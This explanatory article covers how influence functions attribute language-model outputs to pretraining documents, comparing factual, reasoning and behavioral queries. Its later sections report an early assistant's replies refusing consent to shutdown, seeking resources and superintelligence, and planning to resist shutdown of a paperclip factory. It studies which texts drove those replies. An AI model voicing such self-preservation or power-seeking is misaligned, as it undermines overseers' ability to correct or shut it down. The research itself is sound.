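# How the concentration of training-data influence differs between factual, reasoning and behavioral queries

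## What it means for influence to be concentrated

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a language model's output. A language model is a program that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions. Researchers can then try to work out which of these texts contributed to a given answer, and whether they are few or many.

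Three examples from published experiments show why the concentration of influence might depend on the kind of answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a model for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and it answered Mount Everest, 29,029 feet. They also asked for the slope of the line between two points. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a dialogue in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and adds that it enjoys living and learning.

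The height of Everest is a string of digits that must have appeared somewhere in the model's training data, perhaps thousands of times. To find the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), the steps are 8 − 2 = 6, 3 − 1 = 2 and 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The model could have learned this method from textbooks or code even if no training text contained that exact problem. A refusal to be shut down could come from novels about pleading computers, from people writing about their own deaths, or from text with no obvious connection to either.

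A query is a prompt together with the completion under study. The Everest question is a factual query, the slope question is a reasoning query, and the shutdown dialogue is a behavioral query because its completion shows a disposition. In both studies, a document is a stretch of 512 tokens, which is a few paragraphs rather than a whole book or web page. Both teams scored only pretraining documents. For the shutdown query, a high score can therefore explain why the model could already produce a refusal before fine-tuning, as Grosse and colleagues point out, but not why the finished assistant gave that reply instead of another.

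### The influence score

The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to delete it, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this millions of times for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The counterfactual behind them, as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) puts it in plain language, is how the model would change if its training set contained one more copy of a given example. The influence score is the estimated change in the log-probability of the completion. For a document d and a training set of N documents, it is

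$$
\text{score}(d) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})^{\top}\;(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(d)
$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the factor 1/N is the weight of one extra copy.

The first gradient is for the query, and it lists how fast the completion becomes more likely as each parameter increases. The last gradient is the same kind of list for the document, and it gives the direction in which a training step on the document would push the parameters. The score is positive if the two lists mostly agree, because learning the document then makes the completion more likely, and negative if they mostly disagree.

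The inverse of the curvature matrix G sits between the two gradients. G measures how strongly the model's predictions on its training data change when the parameters move in a given direction. Some directions affect predictions on a lot of text, so the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place and one more document can barely shift them. In directions that affect predictions less, one document can shift the parameters further. Inverting G accounts for this difference by multiplying agreement between the gradients by 0.1 where the curvature is 10 and by 10 where it is 0.1. A small constant λ, called damping, keeps the inverse well defined.

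G has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes exact inversion impossible at this scale. Both teams used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent, and both left out the attention parameters. Even with this approximation, researchers have to compute a gradient for every document they score, and doing so for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. They therefore scan a sample, and any ranking or percentage they report describes only that sample. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

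A score of 1 means the log-probability rises by 1, which multiplies the probability of the whole completion by e, about 2.72. A completion with a probability of 1% would rise to 2.7%. A score of 0.01 multiplies the probability by about 1.01.

Raw scores are hard to compare between queries because a long completion has more text to influence than a short one. Ruis and colleagues therefore divided each score by the information in the completion, measured in nats. A completion of probability p carries −ln p nats, so one with a probability of 37% carries 1 nat and one with a probability of 1% carries 4.6. A score of 0.06 is an influence of 0.02 per nat on a completion of 3 nats, but only 0.005 per nat on a completion of 12 nats.

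These influence scores are local estimates. The formula finds the slope for an infinitesimal change in a document's weight and extends it in a straight line. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared such estimates with real retraining and found that they agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks. It split the mismatch into five parts and attributed most of it to a difference in what the two methods measure, rather than to calculation error. Retraining starts from scratch and can produce quite a different model, whereas the formula approximates the effect of starting from the finished model and giving the document more weight, with a penalty for moving away from the current parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues accepted this reading and expected their scores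 to miss abrupt, nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

The scores still pick out documents that matter. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, removed the highest-scoring documents and fine-tuned again. Removing 300 of them raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 23.05, against 22.15 after removing 300 at random. In a harder test, published in November 2026 as *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. The researchers also note that the effect of deleting one example is an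 unreliable target, since it depends heavily on chance differences between training runs.

### Four senses of "concentrated"

"Concentrated" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the influence on a query can be concentrated in one sense but not in another. For example, Anthropic's summary of the first large scan, in 2023, said that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, but that the influence is "still diffuse". Both statements can be true because they refer to different quantities.

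The simplest measure of concentration is the size of the top documents' influence per nat. A document that adds 0.5 per nat explains much of the completion by itself, but if the strongest document in the sample adds 0.001, no single document in the sample does.

Top share is the fraction of a query's total positive influence that comes from its highest-ranked documents, such as the top 1%. It does not depend on the absolute size of the scores, so multiplying every score by a hundred leaves it unchanged.

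An invented example shows how far apart size and top share can be. Take two queries, each with 1,000 scored documents.

| Influence per nat | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten highest documents | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Each of the other 990 documents | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| All 1,000 documents together | 1.19 | 0.149 |
| Share held by the top 1% | 17% | 34% |
| Documents needed to reach half the total | 405 | 255 |

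A is the more concentrated query by size, since its top documents are four times as strong as B's. But A's ordinary documents are also stronger, so its top 1% hold about 17% of its influence while B's hold about 34%, which makes B more concentrated by top share. Size is the better measure for someone who wants to weaken an answer by deleting ten documents, since the deletion takes an estimated 0.2 per nat from A and only 0.05 from B. Top share is better for someone who wants to read ten documents and get a fair picture of what the answer rests on.

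Top share, unlike size, can understate concentration because it counts only positive scores and ignores negative ones. Suppose the background of query A were pure noise, with 495 documents at +0.001 and 495 at −0.001. The noise cancels, so the ten strong documents account for all the net influence. But the positive half of the noise still adds 0.495 to the total, so the top ten's share is only 29%. Grosse and colleagues suspected that their own figures understate concentration for this reason and knew of no good way to correct them.

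A third meaning of concentration is how much influence varies between queries of the same kind. Suppose query A is a factual query whose top documents have an influence of 0.02 per nat, while documents at the same ranks for another factual query have only 0.002. If the top documents for reasoning queries all have an influence near 0.005, influence varies more among the factual queries, even where the averages are close. Ruis and colleagues, who used this measure in their 2024 comparison of facts and reasoning, read high variation as a sign that queries depend on specific and infrequent documents, which a random sample may miss. That is plausible, though a mixture of famous and obscure questions could also produce high variation.

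The last question is whether different queries draw on the same documents. Researchers measure this with a cross-query correlation, which compares the same documents' scores for two queries and runs from −1 to 1. If a second query has the same profile of scores as query A but ten different documents at the top, the correlation is about −0.01. If five of the ten are the same, it is about 0.5, and if all ten are the same, it is 1. Size and top share are identical in all three cases. A high correlation suggests that the documents contribute something general, such as a method, while a correlation near zero suggests that each query has its own sources.

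Discussions of where answers come from often conflate these meanings. Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes: a model that retrieves its answers relies on a limited set of documents that contribute a lot, while a model that generalizes draws on a broad range of documents that each contribute a little to many different questions. As the table shows, however, the top share can be high even when the documents are individually weak.

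### Many weak documents together

Small scores can also add up to a large group effect, which is the joint effect of adding or removing many documents. Suppose a thousand documents each raise the log-probability of a completion by 0.005 nats. Each document alone makes the completion only about 0.5% more likely. If their effects add, together they contribute 5 nats, which multiplies the completion's probability by about 148 (e^5). A completion with a probability of 0.1% would rise to about 15%.

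The condition "if the effects add" matters because real training doesn't guarantee it. Influence scores do add, because the formula multiplies every document's gradient by the same fixed matrix. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the example of two near-duplicates. Each looks highly influential by itself, but adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one, so the sum counts the overlap twice. For removal, the sum can underestimate the combined effect. Deleting one of fifty pages that state the same fact changes little because the other forty-nine remain, but deleting all fifty may erase the fact from the model.

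In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models, using 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, and retrained each time. The groups' summed influence scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effects but usually underestimated their size. The paper also shows that neither pattern has to hold in general. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyzes how summing fails in linear regression. When a group consists of copies of one data point, its joint effect can exceed the sum of the individual effects by any factor. In another case, the two points with the largest individual effects have a smaller joint effect than one of them has alone.

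Sums can also mislead. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) observes that a total near zero may come from a group whose members all have no influence, or from a group whose strong members have opposing effects. Removing half of the second group could change the model a great deal.

Direct evidence for language models is recent and comes from small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that show it directly, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them. Accuracy on the phenomenon fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.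 The models' grasp of a grammatical rule therefore depended in part on a large number of sentences that were not examples of it.

The experiment also used retraining to measure how much different phenomena depend on the same text, which a cross-query correlation only estimates. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. The supporting text was broad but specific to its phenomenon.

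Repetition makes the documents that taught a model a fact harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model fictitious facts, so that they knew exactly which documents each fact came from, and varied how many documents stated it. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the true source first 70% of the time. With fifty, only 45% of the true sources ranked in the top fifty. This is partly because a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token the model predicts with confidence contributes almost nothing to a document's score. A model confidently predicts a widely repeated fact, such as the height of Everest, wherever it occurs, so the pages that taught it may each receive a low score.

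## The first large scan, 2023: heavy tails for every kind of query

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto scanned pretraining data for four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their 29 published queries include seven simple facts, six famous quotations, five problems in mathematics, programming or physics, and six dialogues in which an AI assistant talks about its goals or plays a role. The assistant whose replies they studied was larger than any of the four models, and they were unsure how far the results apply to it.

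At first the team chose candidate documents by word overlap, keeping the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with a query. This reduced the compute needed but missed documents related to the query only in meaning. The team therefore also scanned unfiltered pretraining sequences, about 5 million to study the distribution of scores and at least 10 million for their other experiments. To make these scans feasible, they compressed the query gradients so that dozens fitted in memory at once, which let them compute each document's gradient only once for the whole batch of queries.

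### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix G has a trillion entries. For a single token, the gradient of each weight is the product of two numbers, one from the weight's input and one from its output. An older method, K-FAC, treats these two numbers as statistically independent, so it can build the whole block from two matrices of only a million entries each. These matrices also supply a set of directions in parameter space, which EK-FAC keeps. It remeasures the curvature along each direction because K-FAC's values can be inaccurate. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by one number per direction.

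Roger Grosse recalled in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that the team first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline. In their tests it was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. For a query about inflation, the team ranked 100,000 sequences on the smallest model, once with EK-FAC and once by comparing raw gradients, which leaves out the curvature correction. With EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 sequences contained key words from the query, compared with 10 for raw gradients. The top result for raw gradients was a glossary of terms for damaged used cars.

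The scan covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters. Earlier research had also located factual knowledge in these layers. Leaving out the other layers probably reduces accuracy somewhat. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reported a rank correlation of 0.612 for EK-FAC influence estimates on all parameters, but 0.523 on the MLP layers alone. The eigenvalue correction may matter less, since Sindlinger and colleagues (2026) saw no clear gain from it and used plain K-FAC. EK-FAC on MLP layers is still used, for example in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

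### The shape of the tail

To find out how rare high scores are, Grosse and colleagues took the top 500 of about 5 million scores for each of eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. They then tried to fit several standard distributions to these scores. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the fraction of the top scores that exceed a value x is

$$
P(\text{score} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}
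$$

where x_min is the cutoff at which the tail begins and α differs from query to query. With an α of 3, for example, only one in eight of these scores is more than twice the cutoff, and one in a thousand is more than ten times the cutoff. The highest of the 500 would typically be about eight times the lowest. If the 5 million scores followed a bell curve centered on zero, the highest would be only about 1.4 times the 500th.

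The eight plotted queries are thin evidence for comparing kinds of query. Only one is factual, on what water is made of, and only one is a reasoning query, a physics puzzle about a bullet. The other six are an assistant's replies on subjects such as its goals, its shutdown or the production of paperclips. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight, including the water query, and a third was right at the threshold for rejection. The only factual query plotted therefore doesn't fit the headline result well, though its tail may still be heavy, since a power law is not the only heavy-tailed distribution.

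Ruis and colleagues later plotted ranked influence scores for factual and reasoning queries on other models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and again found power laws. They suspected that noise might explain the steepest curves. In large models, influence functions sometimes give high scores to documents that have large gradients but are unrelated to the query.

Grosse and colleagues also measured top share, this time on the 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If all sequences had equal influence, the top 1% would hold 1%. The team called this a very crude measure because it ignores cancellation by negative scores.

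### Why they still called influence spread out

One percent of 5 million sequences is 50,000. Even for a query at the top of the range, with 52% of its positive influence in the top 1%, that influence could be spread across tens of thousands of sequences.

Grosse and colleagues concluded from the absolute size of the scores that the model had learned such completions from many documents together, not from one or a handful. None of the eight plotted queries had a sequence with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The completions contained far more than 1 nat of information. For example, if a reply has 80 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 50%, the reply contains about 55 nats, and a document with a score of 0.1 accounts for about 0.2% of that.

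The argument is weaker for short facts. If a model gives "hydrogen and oxygen" a probability of 60% after "Water is composed of", the completion carries only about 0.5 nats, and a score of 0.1 would be a fifth of that. The 2023 paper gives raw scores rather than influence per nat, so we cannot tell from its figures whether single documents matter more for facts than for long replies.

Sampling adds further uncertainty because, when scores have a power-law tail, a larger sample will usually contain a higher-scoring top document. With an α of 3, the top document in a corpus 100 times the size of the sample would typically score about 4.6 times as high as the top document in the sample. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably missed sequences more influential than any they showed. Missing them could change the conclusion for a completion of 0.5 nats, though it hardly matters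 for one of 55 nats.

### Facts and quotations

The inflation query pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". For the smallest model, a highly influential sequence comes from an economics text that names this index as the most common measure of inflation. For the largest, one comes from study notes on gross domestic product that contain almost the same sentence. At every model size, the 100 most influential sequences for simple factual queries often contained the information needed for the answer.

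In the larger models, training sequences influenced queries even when the two shared neither wording nor language. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the water query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

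Influential texts do not always state the fact, however. For a small model trained on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues found that only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact contained both of the fact's entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% contained just one. Others contained the relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" next to Germany. These results differ from the 2023 examples partly because Sindlinger and colleagues scored single sentences, which are less likely to contain both entities than the 512-token passages scored in 2023. They also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which favors very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But a long passage can contain the answer and still get its score from other sentences, so the 2023 examples probably overstate how much influence comes from direct statements of a fact.

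Typical assistant replies showed no clear sign of copying, so Grosse and colleagues used the six quotations to check that their scan would detect copying where it existed. The assistant could complete these passages from memory. They included lines from *Hamlet*, the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For these queries, the top 100 sequences all contained near-identical passages, on every model.

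The scores differed widely. On the largest model, the top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top sequence for "Happy families are all alike" scored 0.009, although it reproduces Tolstoy's sentence in full. Part of the difference comes from length, since the Gettysburg completion is several sentences long. The rest may be because the model already gives Tolstoy's line a probability near 100%, which another copy can hardly raise. A low score alone is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned its way to a completion instead of memorizing it.

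### Mathematics and code

The best-known mathematics query in the scan is a school word problem. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out step by step that she sold 72 in all. One programming query consists of the first lines of a binary search, an algorithm that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The team replaced the informative variable names with single letters so that the model could not rely on familiar words.

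| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Economics text that names the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Study notes that name the Consumer Price Index (0.055) |
| Clips | Court document about clips on an elevator hoist (0.411) | Worked explanation of averages, with friends as the example (0.081) |
| Binary search | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java, with ordinary variable names (0.015) |

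For the clips and binary search queries, the small model's influential texts share little with the query except tokens, while the large model's show related methods. The large model's top sequence for the clips problem is a lesson transcript that works through a trigonometry exercise, and two sequences that ranked above the Java binary search contain other code, including a sorting algorithm. The small model's top 100 for binary search also contained real code, but it was less closely related to the task. For the factual query, the influential texts name the answer at both model sizes.

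A physics query followed the same pattern. The user asks where a bullet goes if it is shot into the sky with no gravity or air resistance. Crowdworkers who summarized the top sequences for the largest model described texts on forces, Newton's laws and the muzzle velocity of bullets. One text stated the principle behind the answer, that an object with no force on it keeps moving at constant velocity. Another was about photography, and its only apparent link to the query was the word "shots". For a smaller model, the top sequences included an article about Bitcoin and a description of a rowing machine with water resistance.

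Grosse and colleagues filtered the sequences before selecting these examples. They noticed that when nearly all of a sequence's influence came from a handful of its tokens, the sequence often looked irrelevant. They marked such sequences as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked one that remained. For the clips problem on the small model, they skipped five sequences that mostly repeated tokens such as "add". They did not know whether the influence of such sequences was real or an error of the method. They chose the Java binary search, which ranked third after this filter, because they found it interesting. The examples therefore show that the large model draws on related methods, but not how much of the total influence comes from them.

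In all three rows of the table, the score is lower on the larger model. This may be because a larger model already gives the completion a higher probability, which leaves less for any document to add, rather than because influence becomes more diffuse as models grow. Ruis and colleagues compared scores per nat and found them higher on their 35-billion-parameter model than on their 7-billion-parameter one.

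### Word order and which statements count

The scan also produced a finding that the team had not set out to test. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington", the most influential sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. That order could simply have been more common in the training data. To find out, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote different versions of the statement and computed the influence each would have as a training sequence.

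Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence as long as the name came last. Removing the name brought the influence close to zero. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply but did not vanish. Deleting everything after the name left the influence unchanged, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from the statement that he held the office. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

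The order of the text also mattered for translation. The most influential training sequences for a query that translates English into Mandarin mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. In one example, putting the Mandarin first lowered the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

This probably happens because language models learn to predict each token only from the tokens before it. A sentence that begins with "George Washington" trains the model to predict the office from the name, but not the name from the office. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two tasks also use different parts of the network. The lower layers represent the preceding words, while the upper layers compute the predicted words. An update to one set of layers does not directly change the other.

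Grosse and colleagues warned that real training might carry knowledge across word orders in ways that their local estimates miss. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by training models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on facts about fictitious people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. After training on sentences that gave the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description. When given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts presented name first in training, the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one.

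The two studies complement each other, because Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial facts, while Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models but relied on approximations. Berglund and colleagues also found a matching asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so this result is only suggestive. When "A is B" appears in the prompt, a model can still infer that B is A.

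Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observe that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure theoretically by proving, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained only on the forward relation learns no preference for the correct answer to the reverse question.

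Even a model that can answer in both directions may not store the fact as a single record. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models learned to reverse a fact only if training required them to predict the entity that would otherwise serve only as the cue. Measurements of the models' internal representations suggested that the two directions were stored separately.

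For a factual query, fewer documents may support the answer than a keyword search for the fact suggests. Suppose 1,000 pages say who the first president was, and 300 of them mention the office before the name. Only those 300 train the model to complete "The first President of the United States was", while the other 700 mostly help it answer questions about who Washington was.

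## Shutdown and paperclip queries in the 2023 scan

A document can state who the first President was, but it is less obvious what kind of training text would make a model more likely to say it wants to stay switched on. Grosse and colleagues studied three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant appeared to play a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it serves.

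In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to consent to being switched off. In the superintelligent query, a user asks the assistant only what its goals are, and it answers that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible and defend itself against threats from humans. In the paperclips query, a user asks for a plan to produce a large number of paperclips and suggests thinking like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The assistant proposes building a huge automated factory, defending against attempts to shut down production, and continuing until resources run out.

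This plan resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in a 2014 book. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. The early assistant gave similar replies in many situations, though it often added that they were unrealistic or unethical.

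### The most influential texts

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document for the shutdown query is a passage from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the ship's computer, tells a crew about to leave that it enjoys working with human beings, and one of them comes to believe HAL is lonely. Grosse pointed out in his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that HAL is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this scene. The second most influential document has no AI in it and describes a man dying of thirst in the desert, who is too weak to crawl away from a snake and drinks wiper fluid.

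Grosse and colleagues describe the influential sequences for this query as largely science fiction about lifelike machines, often with some desire for self-preservation. The ten highest-ranked sequences, which they printed, are more mixed. Besides the HAL passage, three involve talking machines: a chatbot's stock replies about fear and anger, a story about a home assistant that locks its owner in and freezes his bank cards, and online comments addressed to a network of alien machines. In another story, an alien mind considers whether to let humanity survive. An argument about abortion and organ donation shares the query's theme of consent. Three others have no clear connection to the query: a conversation between geometric shapes, a story about a truck sale gone wrong, and a political commentary on a US intelligence report.

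The political commentary shares some wording with the query. It contains the phrase "dependence on the continuation of", and the assistant's reply says its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". Shared words may therefore still move some documents to the top of the ranking, even for the largest model.

The results for the other two queries are more uniform. For the superintelligent query, the top document is an essay about a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. For the paperclips query, the top five include a review of a computer game in which the player turns the universe into paperclips, and an essay that explains the paperclip maximizer. According to Grosse's talk, the top 20 were mostly posts from LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, and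 similar texts. Many of them described the paperclip maximizer.

On the 810-million-parameter model, the top documents share words with the replies and little else. For the shutdown query, they include a history of the Anglican church in colonial America, a text that describes an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing", and spam comments about cannabis oil. The top document for the paperclips query repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times. The top document for the superintelligent query is about Minecraft servers, where players gather resources and defend themselves against hostile players.

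The researchers found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences for any of these queries. They probably would have found any that existed, because they also searched the documents with the most word overlap. For the large model, the influential documents therefore resemble the queries mostly in theme, as they did for the mathematics and programming queries. For simple facts, the influential documents often stated the answer.

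### The shutdown query in Korean and Turkish

If the documents influence the large model's reply because of their themes, they should also influence the same reply in another language. Grosse and colleagues tested this with Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown query, using the same method as for the water query.

On the smallest model, the top English sequences had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish translations, as one would expect if those sequences scored highly because of phrases such as "continue existing", which do not occur in the translations. The influence grew with model size, and Grosse said in his talk that on the largest model it was as strong across languages as within English.

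Raw scores may somewhat overstate the influence on the translations. A model that has seen less Korean than English probably finds a Korean reply less predictable, so the reply has more nats that a document can influence. Even so, English wording alone cannot explain a strong influence on Korean text. The effect is also not specific to behavioral queries, since the factual query about water showed the same growth.

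### Tail shape

The power-law exponent α measures how unequal the highest scores are. A lower α means a heavier tail, in which the top documents score further above the rest. Like top share, α does not depend on the absolute size of the scores.

Grosse and colleagues report their lowest exponent, 2.1, for a second paperclip query, in which the user tells the assistant that it now has ten times as many parameters. This time the assistant's plan includes turning all available matter on Earth into paperclips. The exponent is 2.28 for the shutdown query and 2.57 for the water query. Under the paper's power-law formula, about 0.8% of the top 500 scores for the second paperclip query would exceed ten times the cutoff, compared with 0.5% for shutdown and 0.3% for water.

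These percentages may be too low. The paper also reports that all three distributions have an infinite standard deviation, which is true only if α is the exponent of the probability density rather than of the printed formula. Each percentage would then be ten times larger, but their order would stay the same.

By this measure, two behavioral queries are more concentrated than water, the one factual query. The paper's description of the other five queries, which include the original paperclips query and the superintelligent query, implies that their tails are lighter than water's. Behavioral queries therefore fall on both sides of the factual one, so the comparison doesn't show that they are generally more concentrated. It also depends on a poor fit, because the statistical test rejected a power law for water.

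### Which layers carry the influence

EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent, so an influence score is a sum with one term for each layer:

$$
\text{score}(d) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\; q_\ell^{\top}\,(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\, r_\ell
$$

Here q_ℓ is the query's gradient for layer ℓ, r_ℓ is the document's gradient for the same layer, and G_ℓ is that layer's block of the curvature matrix. Each layer's term is that layer's contribution to the document's influence.

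Averaged over 50 queries on the largest model, with 500 sequences for each, influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. Individual kinds of query looked different:

| Kind of query | Where influence lay in the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Simple facts | Upper layers |
| Famous quotations | Upper layers |
| Mathematics and programming | Middle layers |
| Translation | Middle layers |
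| Role-playing | Mostly middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers |

The behavioral queries resemble reasoning queries more than factual ones in how influence is spread across layers. To see how the content differs by layer, Grosse and colleagues re-ranked the 10,000 most influential sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. For the superintelligent query, the top sequence in the upper third was a business text about organizations that "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appears in the assistant's reply. The top sequence in the middle third was the essay about the coffee-fetching robot.

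The factual query about inflation showed the same pattern. The top documents for the upper and lower thirds of the layers both named the Consumer Price Index. The top document for the middle third listed economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, but did not mention the index. Middle layers seem to carry thematic connections for every kind of query, with role-playing and reasoning queries seeming to depend on them more.

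The pattern is less reliable in small models. In the 810-million-parameter model, influence on most role-playing queries still came through the middle layers, except for the superintelligent query, and mathematics and code showed no clear pattern. The location of influence in the network is also separate from its concentration across documents, since a few documents or a million could act through the middle layers.

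### Why the raw scores cannot rank kinds of query

It is tempting to compare the scores printed beside the example documents and conclude that one kind of query depends more on single documents than another. The published scores for the largest model show why this doesn't work:

| Query | Completion | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | 2 words | 0.119 |
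| First President of the United States | 2 words | 0.014 |
| How inflation is measured | 4 words | 0.055 |
| Clips sold in two months | Worked solution | 0.083 |
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | Worked solution | 0.375 |
| The assistant's goals (superintelligent) | 73 words | 0.088 |

The two factual queries with two-word answers differ by a factor of more than eight, and the two word problems differ by a factor of more than four. The superintelligent query falls between the two values in each pair.

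These are also raw scores, not influence per nat. Suppose the 73-word reply about goals carries 70 nats and "the Consumer Price Index" carries 1 nat. The reply's top document would then have an influence of about 0.001 per nat, compared with 0.055 for the inflation document. The behavioral query has the higher raw score, but its top document would be more than 40 times weaker per nat.

Another problem is that the example shown is not always the top-ranked one. The main example for the paperclips query is a passage about a machine that hides its abilities until it can protect itself. It ranked fourth, with a score of 0.075.

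### Imitation or planning

An assistant might object to being shut down because the underlying model has learned how machines in stories behave, or because it has worked out that it cannot pursue a goal once it is switched off. The difference matters for safety because a model that plans could resist shutdown in situations that no story describes, while one that imitates stories may resist only in situations that resemble them.

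Grosse and colleagues considered a range of explanations. At one extreme, the model stitches together phrases from its training data regardless of their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in great psychological detail or runs a sophisticated planning algorithm to decide how the character can best reach its goals. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of agents tend to behave but not why.

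If the model had stitched its replies together from training text, the influential documents should have included near-copies of them. If it had planned the replies, there might have been documents about complex plans. The researchers found neither. They found depictions of lifelike machines and explicit descriptions of how a dangerous AI would behave, as expected if the model was imitating its training data at an abstract level. Since imitation was enough to explain the replies, they saw no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

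They called this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan could come from so many documents that none of them would reach the top of the list. As an invented example, suppose ten essays on AI risk each add 0.08 to the log-probability of a reply, for a total of 0.8. A million ordinary texts about people pursuing goals each add 0.00001, for a total of 10 if their effects add. The ordinary texts contribute more than twelve times as much as the essays, but a reader of the top ten documents would see only the essays.

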